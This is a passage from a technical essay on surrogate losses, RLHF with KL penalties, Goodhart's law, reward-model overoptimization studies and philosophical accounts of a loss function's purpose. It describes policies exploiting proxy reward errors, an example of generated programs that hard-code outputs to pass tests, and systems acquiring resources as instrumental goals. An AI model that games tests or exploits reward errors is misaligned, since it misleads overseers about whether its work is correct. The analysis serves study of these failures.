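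The two readings also suggest different responses when training produces a better model than $\pi_0$. If the penalty is a restraint, it makes sense to adopt the better model as the new reference and continue, but in Bayesian terms this would count the same evidence twice. Ten rounds of training to the optimum with $\beta = 1$, resetting the reference after each round, give a policy proportional to $\pi_0 e^{10r}$, the same as training once with $\beta = 0.1$. The third response's probability would rise from 53% to over 99.9%. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function and reports better pass@1 and pass@$k$ on mathematics problems. A Bayesian could call the reshaped distribution a better prior, but judging it by pass rates treats the prior as a tool for solving problems.

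It also matters whether developers value diversity. For a mathematics problem, one reliable method may be enough. In drug design, researchers count the distinct molecules a model finds, because many candidates fail later. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that people may care only about the best output in translation or summarization, but still consider the full distribution useful for measuring uncertainty.

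Some researchers who want diverse responses still reject $\pi^*$ as the distribution to match. GX-Chen and colleagues regard RLHF as distribution matching, but they want all good responses to have equal probability. Xiao and colleagues want a model's probabilities to match people's preferences. A policy that reached $\pi^*$ exactly would satisfy neither group, so for them $\pi^*$ is also a surrogate.

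## Gaps left by a surrogate and gaps left by a learned proxy

Training with a KL penalty takes the reward model's scores as given, whether it maximizes reward or fits a distribution. Those scores predict which response people would choose, and people's choices are only evidence of which response would help them. Training an assistant with PPO therefore involves four quantities, each standing in for the next: the clipped objective, the expected reward-model score, people's comparisons and helpfulness.

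The trained model can fall short at every link. The shortfall is called a surrogate gap when the target is a written-down quantity and a Goodhart gap when the target is the intended outcome. The table covers four questions about each link.

| Link | Has anyone written the target down? | Can one measure it on held-out data? | Does the gap shrink with more data and capacity? | Does it grow with harder optimization? |
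|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped objective to reward-model score | Yes | Yes, by scoring new responses | Partly | Yes, within one batch |
| Reward-model score to people's comparisons | Partly, as agreement with their choices | Yes, by asking people again | Yes | Yes |
| People's comparisons to helpfulness | No | Only through another proxy | Not with more comparisons of the same kind | Probably |

The table's first two questions determine whether a gap is a surrogate gap or a Goodhart gap. The last two, about data and optimization, can't reliably separate them. Harder optimization worsened the surrogate gap in the two-move game, and more data would not have closed the one in the one-weight classifier. These two questions are about the cause of a gap, and they help a developer decide whether to collect more data, change the model or stop earlier.

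### A surrogate gap that more data does not close

Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. Like the error rate, this share changes in steps, so engineers replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the applicant's score. The simplest choice is the score itself, which means requiring both groups to have the same average score. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier can meet such a requirement and still be unfair, especially if some applicants are far from the decision boundary.

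Suppose two groups have ten applicants each. In the first, one applicant scores 9 and nine score −1. In the second, nine score 1 and one scores −9. Both groups average zero, but a classifier that accepts positive scores accepts 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. Adding more applicants with the same distribution of scores would not change this gap.

Anyone can detect this gap, though, by counting acceptances, and it is easy to reduce. Yao and colleagues recommend a bounded, S-shaped function, which limits the influence of extreme scores. With the standard sigmoid, the two averages in the example are 0.34 and 0.66, so the classifier no longer meets the requirement.

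### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart warned in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns "tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on them. The warning is now usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. People caught rats, cut off their tails and released the rats to breed.

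*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both claims hold because a developer can correct the estimate of quality by halving a response's score above average, but cannot tell which of two responses with the same score owes more to noise. Picking the highest-scoring response is still the best choice, and harder selection keeps improving quality.

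In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Suppose the quality of an answer $L$ hundred words long is $4L - L^2$, which is highest at 200 words. A reward model fitted to answers of about 100 words might learn the line $2L + 1$, which is accurate near that length. At 400 words, it predicts a quality of 9, but the true quality is 0.

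*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect, as when a teacher raises students' marks without improving what they know. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer may raise its score without adding information. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as Hanoi's rat catchers.

### The gold reward experiment of 2022

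Measuring how a policy's true quality changes as it optimizes a reward model would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a large reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by PPO or by Best-of-N sampling, and computed the proxy and gold scores as optimization increased.

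The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{Best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how soon they run out. The Best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A figure caption in the paper mislabels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$.

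Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and for reinforcement learning the same $\alpha$ fitted all sizes. A small change in $\beta$ can move the peak substantially. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy is 7.4 nats from the starting model and has a gold score of 1.36. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gold score there to 1.79.

The researchers chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This successful prediction is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite, so it cannot hold for very small changes.

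More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the decline. One pass over four times as many comparisons helped, but four passes over the same comparisons did not. A KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

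Strictly speaking, the experiment measures a surrogate gap, because a computer can evaluate the gold score. The experiment models the link between reward scores and people's choices, and using a computable target made the decline visible. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it does not model the link between those choices and helpfulness. People may choose a response that only appears to be what they wanted.

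One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates this. The best of ten responses by proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). The best of 1,000 was about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), which is the kind of failure the experiment was designed to detect. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold model therefore rated this worse answer above the correct one, and nothing in the experiment would count that as an error.

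### Later work on how much optimization the data can support

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods such as DPO, replacing the gold score with GPT-4's judgments of which response was better. The formula fit with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

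Gao and colleagues had not found a clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

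$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. At best they identify the highest reward among these, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from $3.77\sigma$ to $5.16\sigma$. That is 37% more for 500 times the data.

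The formula also suggests stopping optimization once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, because moving further from the starting model then cannot raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each number of comparisons $M$, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward that Best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, their formula, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than their formula when the labels were noisy. The results are good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments did not include policy training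 or human labels.

### Why the gold score can fall

Regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot explain the decline, because quality would keep rising with the proxy score. One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, where the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in utility.

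For example, suppose the probability that a response's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. About one response in $10^{18}$ then has an error above a million. If a policy raises that share to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the starting model, its average proxy reward rises by more than 10, while its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take at least 50 nats. A KL penalty therefore hardly discourages exploitation under the first distribution, though it does when errors are normal.

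El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines the effect of over-optimization. They call the law *weak* when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. By these definitions, "catastrophic Goodhart" is weak, because utility returns to its starting level.

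Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty can raise utility without limit. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{U/\beta}$, where the proxy reward $U$ is the sum of utility $V$ and error $X$. This weight is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so when $V$ and $X$ are independent, the policy favors high utility just as it would without the error.

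The two open reward models they examined seemed light-tailed. The highest-reward token sequence their search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment, though a better search might find more extreme rewards.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility are not independent in practice. In their example, quality is normally distributed and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average and noisy for the rest. The highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so quality never rises above 1, however strongly one selects for a high proxy score. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the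 noise makes the best responses in the middle group the most likely to reach a very high score.) Real reward models may have a similar problem if they are least accurate on the unusual responses that optimization finds.

### Low error and high regret

The consistency theorems guarantee that a small enough excess surrogate risk gives a small excess error. But a small average error in a reward model does not guarantee a policy with similarly small regret, the difference in true reward between the best policy and the one chosen.

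Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 0.9, and the reward model is exact except on one bad response, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 1. The starting model produces this response once in 10,000 times, so the average error on its responses is 0.0001. A policy that maximizes the score always produces it and has a regret of 0.9. With Best-of-N, the chance of returning it is 0.1% for ten samples and 63% for 10,000.

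In classification, the model's answers do not change which patients arrive, so the theorem can average the surrogate and the error over the same distribution. A policy chooses its own responses, and optimization moves it toward those whose scores are too high. The bound has to include how far it can move. If the average absolute error under the starting model is $\varepsilon$, and no policy may give a response more than $C$ times its starting probability, then

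$$\text{regret} \le 2C\varepsilon$$

To see why, compare the policy that maximizes the score with the truly best policy under the same limit. The score can be at most $C\varepsilon$ above the first policy's true value and at most $C\varepsilon$ below the second's. In the example, the bound on regret is 0.002 when $C = 10$, but it is 2 when $C = 10{,}000$, which is uninformative.

With finitely many possible responses, the regret still goes to zero as the error does, which is a form of consistency. But the error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest response that could mislead the policy, and no realistic set of comparisons achieves that for long texts. Aouad and colleagues describe a related 2023 theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, in which a policy trained on the estimated reward can still fail even though the estimate converges to the true reward. Training on a pessimistic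 estimate, which lowers scores where data are scarce, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant responses.

### Both gaps in one training run

Preference training can leave both kinds of gap. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Most of the models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known open models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. The researchers calculated that perfect optimization of the training objective would typically have given 93% to 99% without the adjustment.

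DPO's loss depends on how much the two probabilities have changed since the start, so it can fall a long way before the ranking changes. If the starting model gives the preferred response a log-probability $c$ lower than the other's, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on it is at most

$$\ln(1+e^{-\beta c})$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the model ranks the pair correctly. At a loss of 0.2, the model has made up 15 of the 20 nats and still ranks the pair wrongly. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order by the time the validation loss was lowest.

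This is a surrogate gap, because ranking accuracy has an exact definition and anyone with the pairs can compute it. The gap's size is less certain, because the calculation of perfect optimization treats a unanimous vote as a preference of almost 100%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a preference of 99% can overcome a difference of 46 nats, but a preference of 60% can overcome only 4. A unanimous vote by a few raters is not enough to tell whether the true preference is closer to 99% or 60%.

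The gap may also matter less than it seems. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, so a model with low ranking accuracy does not necessarily write bad responses. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

They therefore also measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to a baseline's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the starting model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling. This divergence looks like a Goodhart gap, since training improved ranking accuracy while the responses got worse. But the evidence that they got worse comes from GPT-4's preferences, which are another proxy for what people want.

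Automatic tests of computer programs are another mixed case. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks and passes the tests on 80. An engineer reads the programs and finds that 20 of the passing ones merely return hard-coded outputs that match the tests. She also finds that 10 of the 20 failing programs are correct but were rejected because the tests require a function name that the task never mentioned. The pass rate is 80%, but 70% of the programs are correct, and only 60 of those 70 passed.

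If the specification defines what counts as correct, better tests can remove both errors, while more training on the old tests can make the cheating worse. Sometimes the specification doesn't cover a case, such as a program finding the answer in a file that nobody told it to avoid. Someone then has to decide whether that counts as a solution. Once they write the rule down, part of the intended outcome becomes measurable.

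### Is the difference only one of degree?

The distinction may seem to be only a matter of degree if writing a rule down can turn one kind of gap into the other. Gao and colleagues note that even overfitting can count as Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes the regressional kind is very broad. Such a definition would also cover a classifier that lowers its log loss but makes more errors. What can be measured also depends on how much money is available. A company that cannot define helpfulness can still pay thousands of people to use its assistant for a month and ask them whether it solved their problems.

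The boundary between surrogate gaps and Goodhart gaps is therefore not sharp. A mismatch between reward scores and human comparisons is a surrogate gap if the developer wants to predict what labellers choose, but a Goodhart gap if the developer wants the labellers' considered judgment and treats their quick choices as evidence of it.

But the distinction still affects what a developer can do. A developer in the 2022 experiment who had access to the gold score could have stopped at its peak, but one who had only the proxy score would have seen it still rising and had no reason to stop. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not expose a mistake that all the labellers share, because the held-out labels would contain it too. The month-long trial might expose it, if users noticed that the advice had failed them.

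## Theories of what an artifact is for, applied to a loss function

Calling poor accuracy a failure of cross-entropy training assumes that cross-entropy was supposed to produce accuracy. Philosophers have several theories of what gives an artifact its purpose, and not all of them support this assumption.

An artifact, on the standard definition, is something people make intentionally for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces this definition to Aristotle. Software and languages are candidates as well as solid objects. The formula $-\ln p$ is a doubtful case, because mathematicians may have discovered it rather than made it. But a loss that an engineer chooses and writes into a training program is as much an artifact as the rest of the program.

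Philosophers have applied theories of function to trained models and AI systems. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses the numerical representations that a program learns for words. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) counts the "training engine" among an AI system's structural components. No published work seems to have applied the theories to a training loss, so the conclusions about cross-entropy below are inferences that the theories' proponents might not accept.

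*Technological Understanding* (2025) distinguishes an artifact's direct aim from its ultimate aim, which the direct aim only approximates. This distinction helps show where the theories disagree. An artifact's direct aim might be to produce a medical image of a certain resolution, while its ultimate aim is better diagnosis. For an image classifier, a low average log loss is a direct aim, and accurate labels are the ultimate aim.

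### What cross-entropy is for, according to each theory

Karen Neander and John Searle hold that people's intentions determine an artifact's function. For Neander, it is enough that a designer selects a thing hoping it will have some effect. Someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. An engineer who picks cross-entropy because she hopes for few errors gives it the function of reducing errors. A weather forecaster who picks the same line of code to get good probabilities of rain gives it a different function. This fits the earlier observation that one cannot tell from the training code whether a loss is a surrogate.

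However, an engineer can intend several things at once, each as a means to the next. She wants a usable gradient so that the classifier makes few errors, and she wants few errors so that people can find their pictures. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, mention that Neander later chose the lowest applicable level of description when saying what a biological part was selected for. If the same rule held for losses, the function of cross-entropy would be to supply the gradient, not to reduce errors.

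Searle adds a class of functions that depend on collective acceptance. A banknote, for example, is money because people accept it as money. Cross-entropy is useful for training because it has a usable slope where the 0-1 loss has none, and agreement cannot change that. A benchmark's official score is closer to the banknote, because it is official only as long as people agree to rank models by it.

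Ruth Millikan defines an artifact's *direct proper function* by its history, as the effect for which people reproduced earlier artifacts of its kind. Engineers have copied cross-entropy from one project to the next because classifiers trained with it did well, usually judged by error rate. This history favors accuracy as the function. One could object that it also supports providing a usable gradient, since every success involved one. But engineers would have abandoned a loss that gave good gradients and inaccurate classifiers, and they would have kept one without gradients if another method had made it produce accurate classifiers. The argument is weaker for recent copies if engineers now use cross-entropy mainly because it is the default, a status for which Hui and colleagues found little theory or evidence.

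Millikan also recognizes *derived proper functions*, which an item gets from the function of whatever produced it. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has had before. The shade still has the function of camouflage, because the mechanism that changes the color has the function of producing camouflage. Artifacts get derived functions from the intentions behind them in the same way. The direct and derived functions usually coincide, but they can differ. If a clinic trains on cross-entropy to get probabilities, the loss's derived function is to produce good probabilities, even if most earlier engineers copied the loss to get accurate labels.

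Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas base an artifact's function on a *use plan*, which designers formulate and communicate to users. The plan must be justified partly by what the artifact can physically do. For cross-entropy, the plan might be to collect labelled examples, minimize the average log loss by gradient descent, check the model on held-out data and predict the most probable class. Users learn the plan from textbooks and software manuals, and experiments and consistency theorems help justify it. On this account, the loss's function is to produce accurate labels as part of the plan.

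This account suits the theory of surrogate losses particularly well because a use plan includes the rule that turns probabilities into decisions. Using log loss with a different threshold is a different plan, so the same formula can have two functions.

Beth Preston's account does not make intentions decisive. She accepts Millikan's direct proper functions and adds *system functions*, taken from Robert Cummins. A component's system function is the causal role it plays in a larger system. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it can also work as a saucer under a potted plant. In a training program, the causal role of cross-entropy is to supply gradients. Adding 5 to the loss on every example would not change any gradient, so training would produce the same model. The change would matter only if someone used the loss value itself, for example to compare two models.

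On Cummins's approach, cross-entropy's role is to supply gradients only if the system being explained is the training program. In a company's photo search, its role is to help make the search accurate. The approach therefore doesn't single out the gradient until one chooses which system to explain, and intentions don't single out accuracy either.

### A loss that nobody has used before

The engineer in the earlier example meant the steeper hinge loss to discourage mistakes, but it favors neither class when the labels at an input are close to evenly split. Nobody has copied this loss because it worked before, so it has no direct proper function.

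On Neander's theory, the loss is for reducing mistakes and does this badly. Millikan's derived functions give the same result, because a new can opener that doesn't work is still supposed to open cans. For Houkes and Vermaas, the answer depends on whether the engineer had good enough reason to believe her plan would work. Her loss follows the usual recipe for a surrogate, but anyone who knew the test for whether a convex loss is calibrated would have expected problems.

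The causal-role account does not identify the failure, because the loss supplies gradients well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that exclude intentions must either accept that failed prototypes have no function or bring intentions back in for these cases. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends Millikan's solution, arguing that every selection-based theory of function needs derived functions.

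If intention alone were enough, functions would be too easy to create. A company that hopes its next-token training will lead to a cure for cancer would give the next-token loss the function of curing cancer. A chapter in *Doing Things with Things* also denies that designers' intentions are sufficient. Houkes and Vermaas's demand for a justification seems sensible. It excludes the cancer cure but allows Mohri and Zhong's linear-core losses to have a function from the day of publication, since the paper provides a plan and a theorem to support it.

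The hardest case for theories that base function on past success is a copied part that has never worked. Tang and Munos described a KL penalty whose gradient averages zero, so it adds only noise to training. Suppose programmers keep copying it because they believe it keeps a policy close to its starting model. Preston calls such functions *phantom functions*, and a standard example is that of a talisman meant to ensure fertility. On Neander's account, the penalty's function is to limit the policy's movement. If a function requires earlier copies to have succeeded, the penalty has no such function, although every programmer who uses it would say it does.

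### A low loss with poor accuracy

The one-weight classifier misclassified 80% of cases at the weight that minimized log loss, although another weight would have misclassified only 20%. This raises the question of whether the loss malfunctioned or the engineer misapplied it.

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artifact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a cracked windshield wiper. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an undesirable side effect that similar artifacts don't have, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

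The log loss did not dysfunction, because any other copy of the code would have led to the same weight. Floridi and colleagues describe a program that was meant to multiply two numbers but adds them because of a programmer's mistake. Every copy adds correctly, so no copy dysfunctions, and the fault lies in the design. The engineer with the one-weight classifier made a different mistake. She wrote the formula she meant to write, but wrongly expected that minimizing it with a single weight would give few errors.

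A telephone that fails to hold a door open is not malfunctioning, because holding doors open is not its function. Some problems with losses are similar misuses. For example, the handwritten-digit network's confidence was far too low because researchers put its squared-loss outputs through softmax, a step that is not part of the usual plan for using squared loss.

The one-weight classifier is arguably a misapplication too, because engineers normally give a linear model an intercept, and an intercept would have removed all the errors. But someone can follow the plan and still get poor accuracy, because the consistency theorem allows a large excess error alongside a small excess log loss. An engineer who counted on better accuracy expected more than the theorem guarantees.

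Whether the trained classifier is *incorrect* depends on the specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (Angius, Primiero and Turner 2025) describes a computational system as a series of levels, from people's intentions through the specification, algorithm and code to the physical execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for those below it, and Turner describes a specification as having "correctness jurisdiction" over an artifact. If the specification was to minimize log loss with one weight, the program is correct and the specification fails to express what the engineer wanted. If the specification was an error rate below 25%, the program is incorrect, and choosing log loss for this model was a mistake in the algorithm.

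Turner distinguishes specifications from models by what people correct when there is a mismatch. They correct a model when it doesn't match the system it describes, but correct the system when it doesn't match its specification. An engineer who finds a low log loss and a high error rate usually changes the loss, the network or the data rather than redefining accuracy to agree with the log loss. By this test, the error rate is the specification and the log loss is part of the system built to meet it.

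The test works for most classifiers, but engineers sometimes revise specifications. Guo and colleagues treated overconfidence in accurate networks as a defect to repair, although it would not be a defect if accuracy were the only requirement. In effect, they added a requirement, and log loss on new data measures part of what it covers.

A loss might also misfunction by producing overconfident networks. According to Floridi and colleagues, a type of artifact misfunctions if its normal use typically has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and if a comparable type could do the same job without that effect. By this definition, cars that pollute do not misfunction while people have no practical alternative, but they would once clean cars became widely available at a similar cost. Repeated training on cross-entropy typically produces overconfident networks, which is a reason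 not to rely on them in a self-driving car. The focal loss reduces the problem with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases, so cross-entropy seems to meet the definition. Overconfidence could therefore have changed from an unavoidable drawback into a misfunction when better-calibrated losses appeared, even though cross-entropy itself stayed the same.

The side effect seems to belong to the whole training procedure, since the population log loss penalizes overconfidence. The training program is therefore a better candidate for misfunction than the formula.

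Causal roles alone cannot support any of these judgments. Angius and colleagues describe an app that blocks calls from call centers and then starts blocking the owner's contacts. If a function is only what a thing does, blocking contacts is a new function of the app, not a fault. Likewise, leading the one-weight classifier to an 80% error rate would be one of the log loss's functions. Millikan similarly argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that all nonhistorical accounts deal badly with things that can't perform their functions. Preston avoids the difficulty by keeping proper functions alongside system functions.

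### A language model's loss put to another use

Engineers can also use a language model to compress text. Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to encode a text $y$ in about $-\log_2 q(y)$ bits, where $q(y)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. The three-token text with a probability of 0.09 would need about 3.5 bits, plus a small fixed overhead. For someone who wants small files, the log loss on the text being compressed is, apart from the unit, the quantity she wants to minimize rather than a surrogate for it, although whoever decompresses the files also needs a copy of the model.

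Anomaly detection uses the loss to find unusual inputs. For example, a company can run a trained model over its server logs and flag the lines with an unusually high loss. If most lines average 1 nat per token and one line averages 6, an engineer should probably look at it. The program never computes a gradient or tries to make the loss small, so the purpose of the loss in this system is neither accuracy nor supplying gradients.

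For Neander, the new use gives the loss a new function immediately, as with the shoe. Preston would say that the loss has a new system function but keeps its old proper function until people start reproducing it for the new purpose. So if the detector misses an intrusion, on Neander's account we can say that the loss failed at its function, while on Preston's it may only have been a poor substitute for a purpose-built detector.

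Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, propose a stricter test for when a new use changes what a thing is. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its maker added colors and molds to make it better to play with. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its maker designed it to displace water and has not changed the basic product much since, so they conclude that it is still just a water displacer. By this test, a company that runs an unmodified model over its logs does not turn the loss into a detection tool. The loss would become one if engineers began to adjust how they compute it so that it flagged more intrusions and fewer harmless lines.

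Compression fits the test less neatly because it is not really a new use. Claude Shannon connected the logarithm of a probability with the length of a code in 1948, long before anyone trained a neural language model. On a historical account, what the formula is for depends on which line of copies one follows. The formula in a compression program may descend from Shannon's theory of communication, while the same formula in a classifier descends from its use in pattern recognition.

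Grzankowski and colleagues apply the test to language models, not to losses. They argue that a fine-tuned model is more than a next-token predictor because developers have optimized it to answer questions and give advice. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what different kinds of training respond to. During pretraining, a false continuation lowers the loss if it matches the text, so pretraining doesn't select against falsehood as such, though human feedback can.

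These arguments concern what gradient descent selects within one training run, but engineers also select losses across many runs. They keep using the next-token loss because the models it produces are useful after further training. The loss can therefore have the function of producing useful models, even if each pretrained model has only the function of predicting tokens.

### The purpose of a loss and the goals of a model

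Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a model may have a function without pursuing any goal. AlexNet, from 2012, has the function of classifying images. Its answer to one image has no effect on the next image, and training corrects each answer separately. DQN, a system trained to play Atari games using the score, learned to make moves that earned nothing immediately but led to higher scores later. Butlin counts DQN as an agent but not AlexNet, because only DQN's training depended on what its outputs led to.

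Butlin also considers a system trained by supervised learning to copy such an agent's moves. Its designer could want what DQN's designers wanted, a system that plays the game well, and the two systems could behave identically. Butlin still denies that the copy is an agent, because its training only compared each move with the correct one. If he is right, neither the purpose of a loss nor the behavior it produces determines whether the model has goals.

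A pretrained language model isn't an agent by Butlin's criterion either, because its outputs during training do not affect its later inputs. The criterion is harder to apply to a model trained with PPO. If each token counts as an action, every action changes the next input, and the model learns from the reward that follows. If the whole response counts as one action, training resembles a "bandit" problem, in which a system learns which option gives the most reward but its choices do not change the situation it faces. Butlin says systems for such problems are generally not agents. With a single reward for the whole response, the basic policy gradient is the same under both descriptions, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The case for agency is clearer when a model uses tools over many steps and receives new information after each one.

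A model can also come to seek things that its designers did not intend the loss to produce. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) gives the example of training that rewards long-term planning. If resources are limited where the system operates, it may need to acquire them to succeed, even if nobody specified that as a goal. The paper does not classify this as a malfunction, because the system is still operating according to its actual structure.

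The purpose of a loss does not determine what a model learns to rely on, even if the model has no goals. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimizing the loss. The two classifiers of cows and camels had equal losses on every training photograph, so on this view their weights have the same function. An engineer could have trained both for the same purpose, yet one relies mainly on the animal's shape and the other on the background.

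## Competing answers to which quantity is the objective

Theories of artifact function differ on what cross-entropy is for, and people who build or study AI systems disagree in a similar way about the objective of training. The simplest answer is that the objective is the loss the program computes. Another is that it is the target loss or the intended outcome, since engineers choose the computed loss only as a means to these. There may also be no single objective, because the relevant quantity depends on what one wants to know about a training run. Some researchers go further and consider "objective" a misleading word for a loss.

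One can test the computed loss against the target by changing one of them, keeping the other fixed and checking what happens to training.

### Changing a classifier's loss or its target

If an engineer who wants few errors switches from log loss to the Brier score, the target stays the same but every update changes. For a picture of a cat to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.40, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score is −0.60 with log loss and −0.29 with the Brier score. For a picture of a cat at 0.01, the slopes are −0.99 and −0.02, so log loss raises the model's score about 50 times as fast.

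Suppose a clinic trains a model with log loss because it wants a low error rate, then decides that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it retrains with the same loss, data, code and random seed, every gradient and the final weights will be the same as before. This is the best argument for treating the computed loss as the objective, because the updates depend on that loss and not on what the clinic wants.

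But the clinic may still end up with a different model, even though the new target doesn't change the gradients. Suppose the program saves two versions of the network during the run. On held-out patients, the earlier version misses 20 cases and raises 60 false alarms, while the later one misses 30 cases and raises 30 false alarms. By plain error, the later version is better, with 60 mistakes instead of 80. Under the new target, which counts each missed case as nine false alarms, the earlier version is better, with a weighted total of 240 instead of 300.

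Over several runs, engineers replace a loss that leads to poor accuracy, and when the target changes, they change the threshold or the loss to suit it. They treat the loss as more replaceable than the target, which is the best argument for calling the target the objective.

### The same tests on PPO

In the two-move game, the policy continues with probability $p$, and the expected return is highest at $p = 0.25$. The table shows what happens if PPO maximizes its clipped objective exactly for each batch, starting from $p = 0.10$.

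| Clipping limit $\varepsilon$ | Points lost by continuing on the second move | $p$ after one batch | Range in which $p$ stays after approaching the best value | Best $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.225 to 0.275 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.125 |

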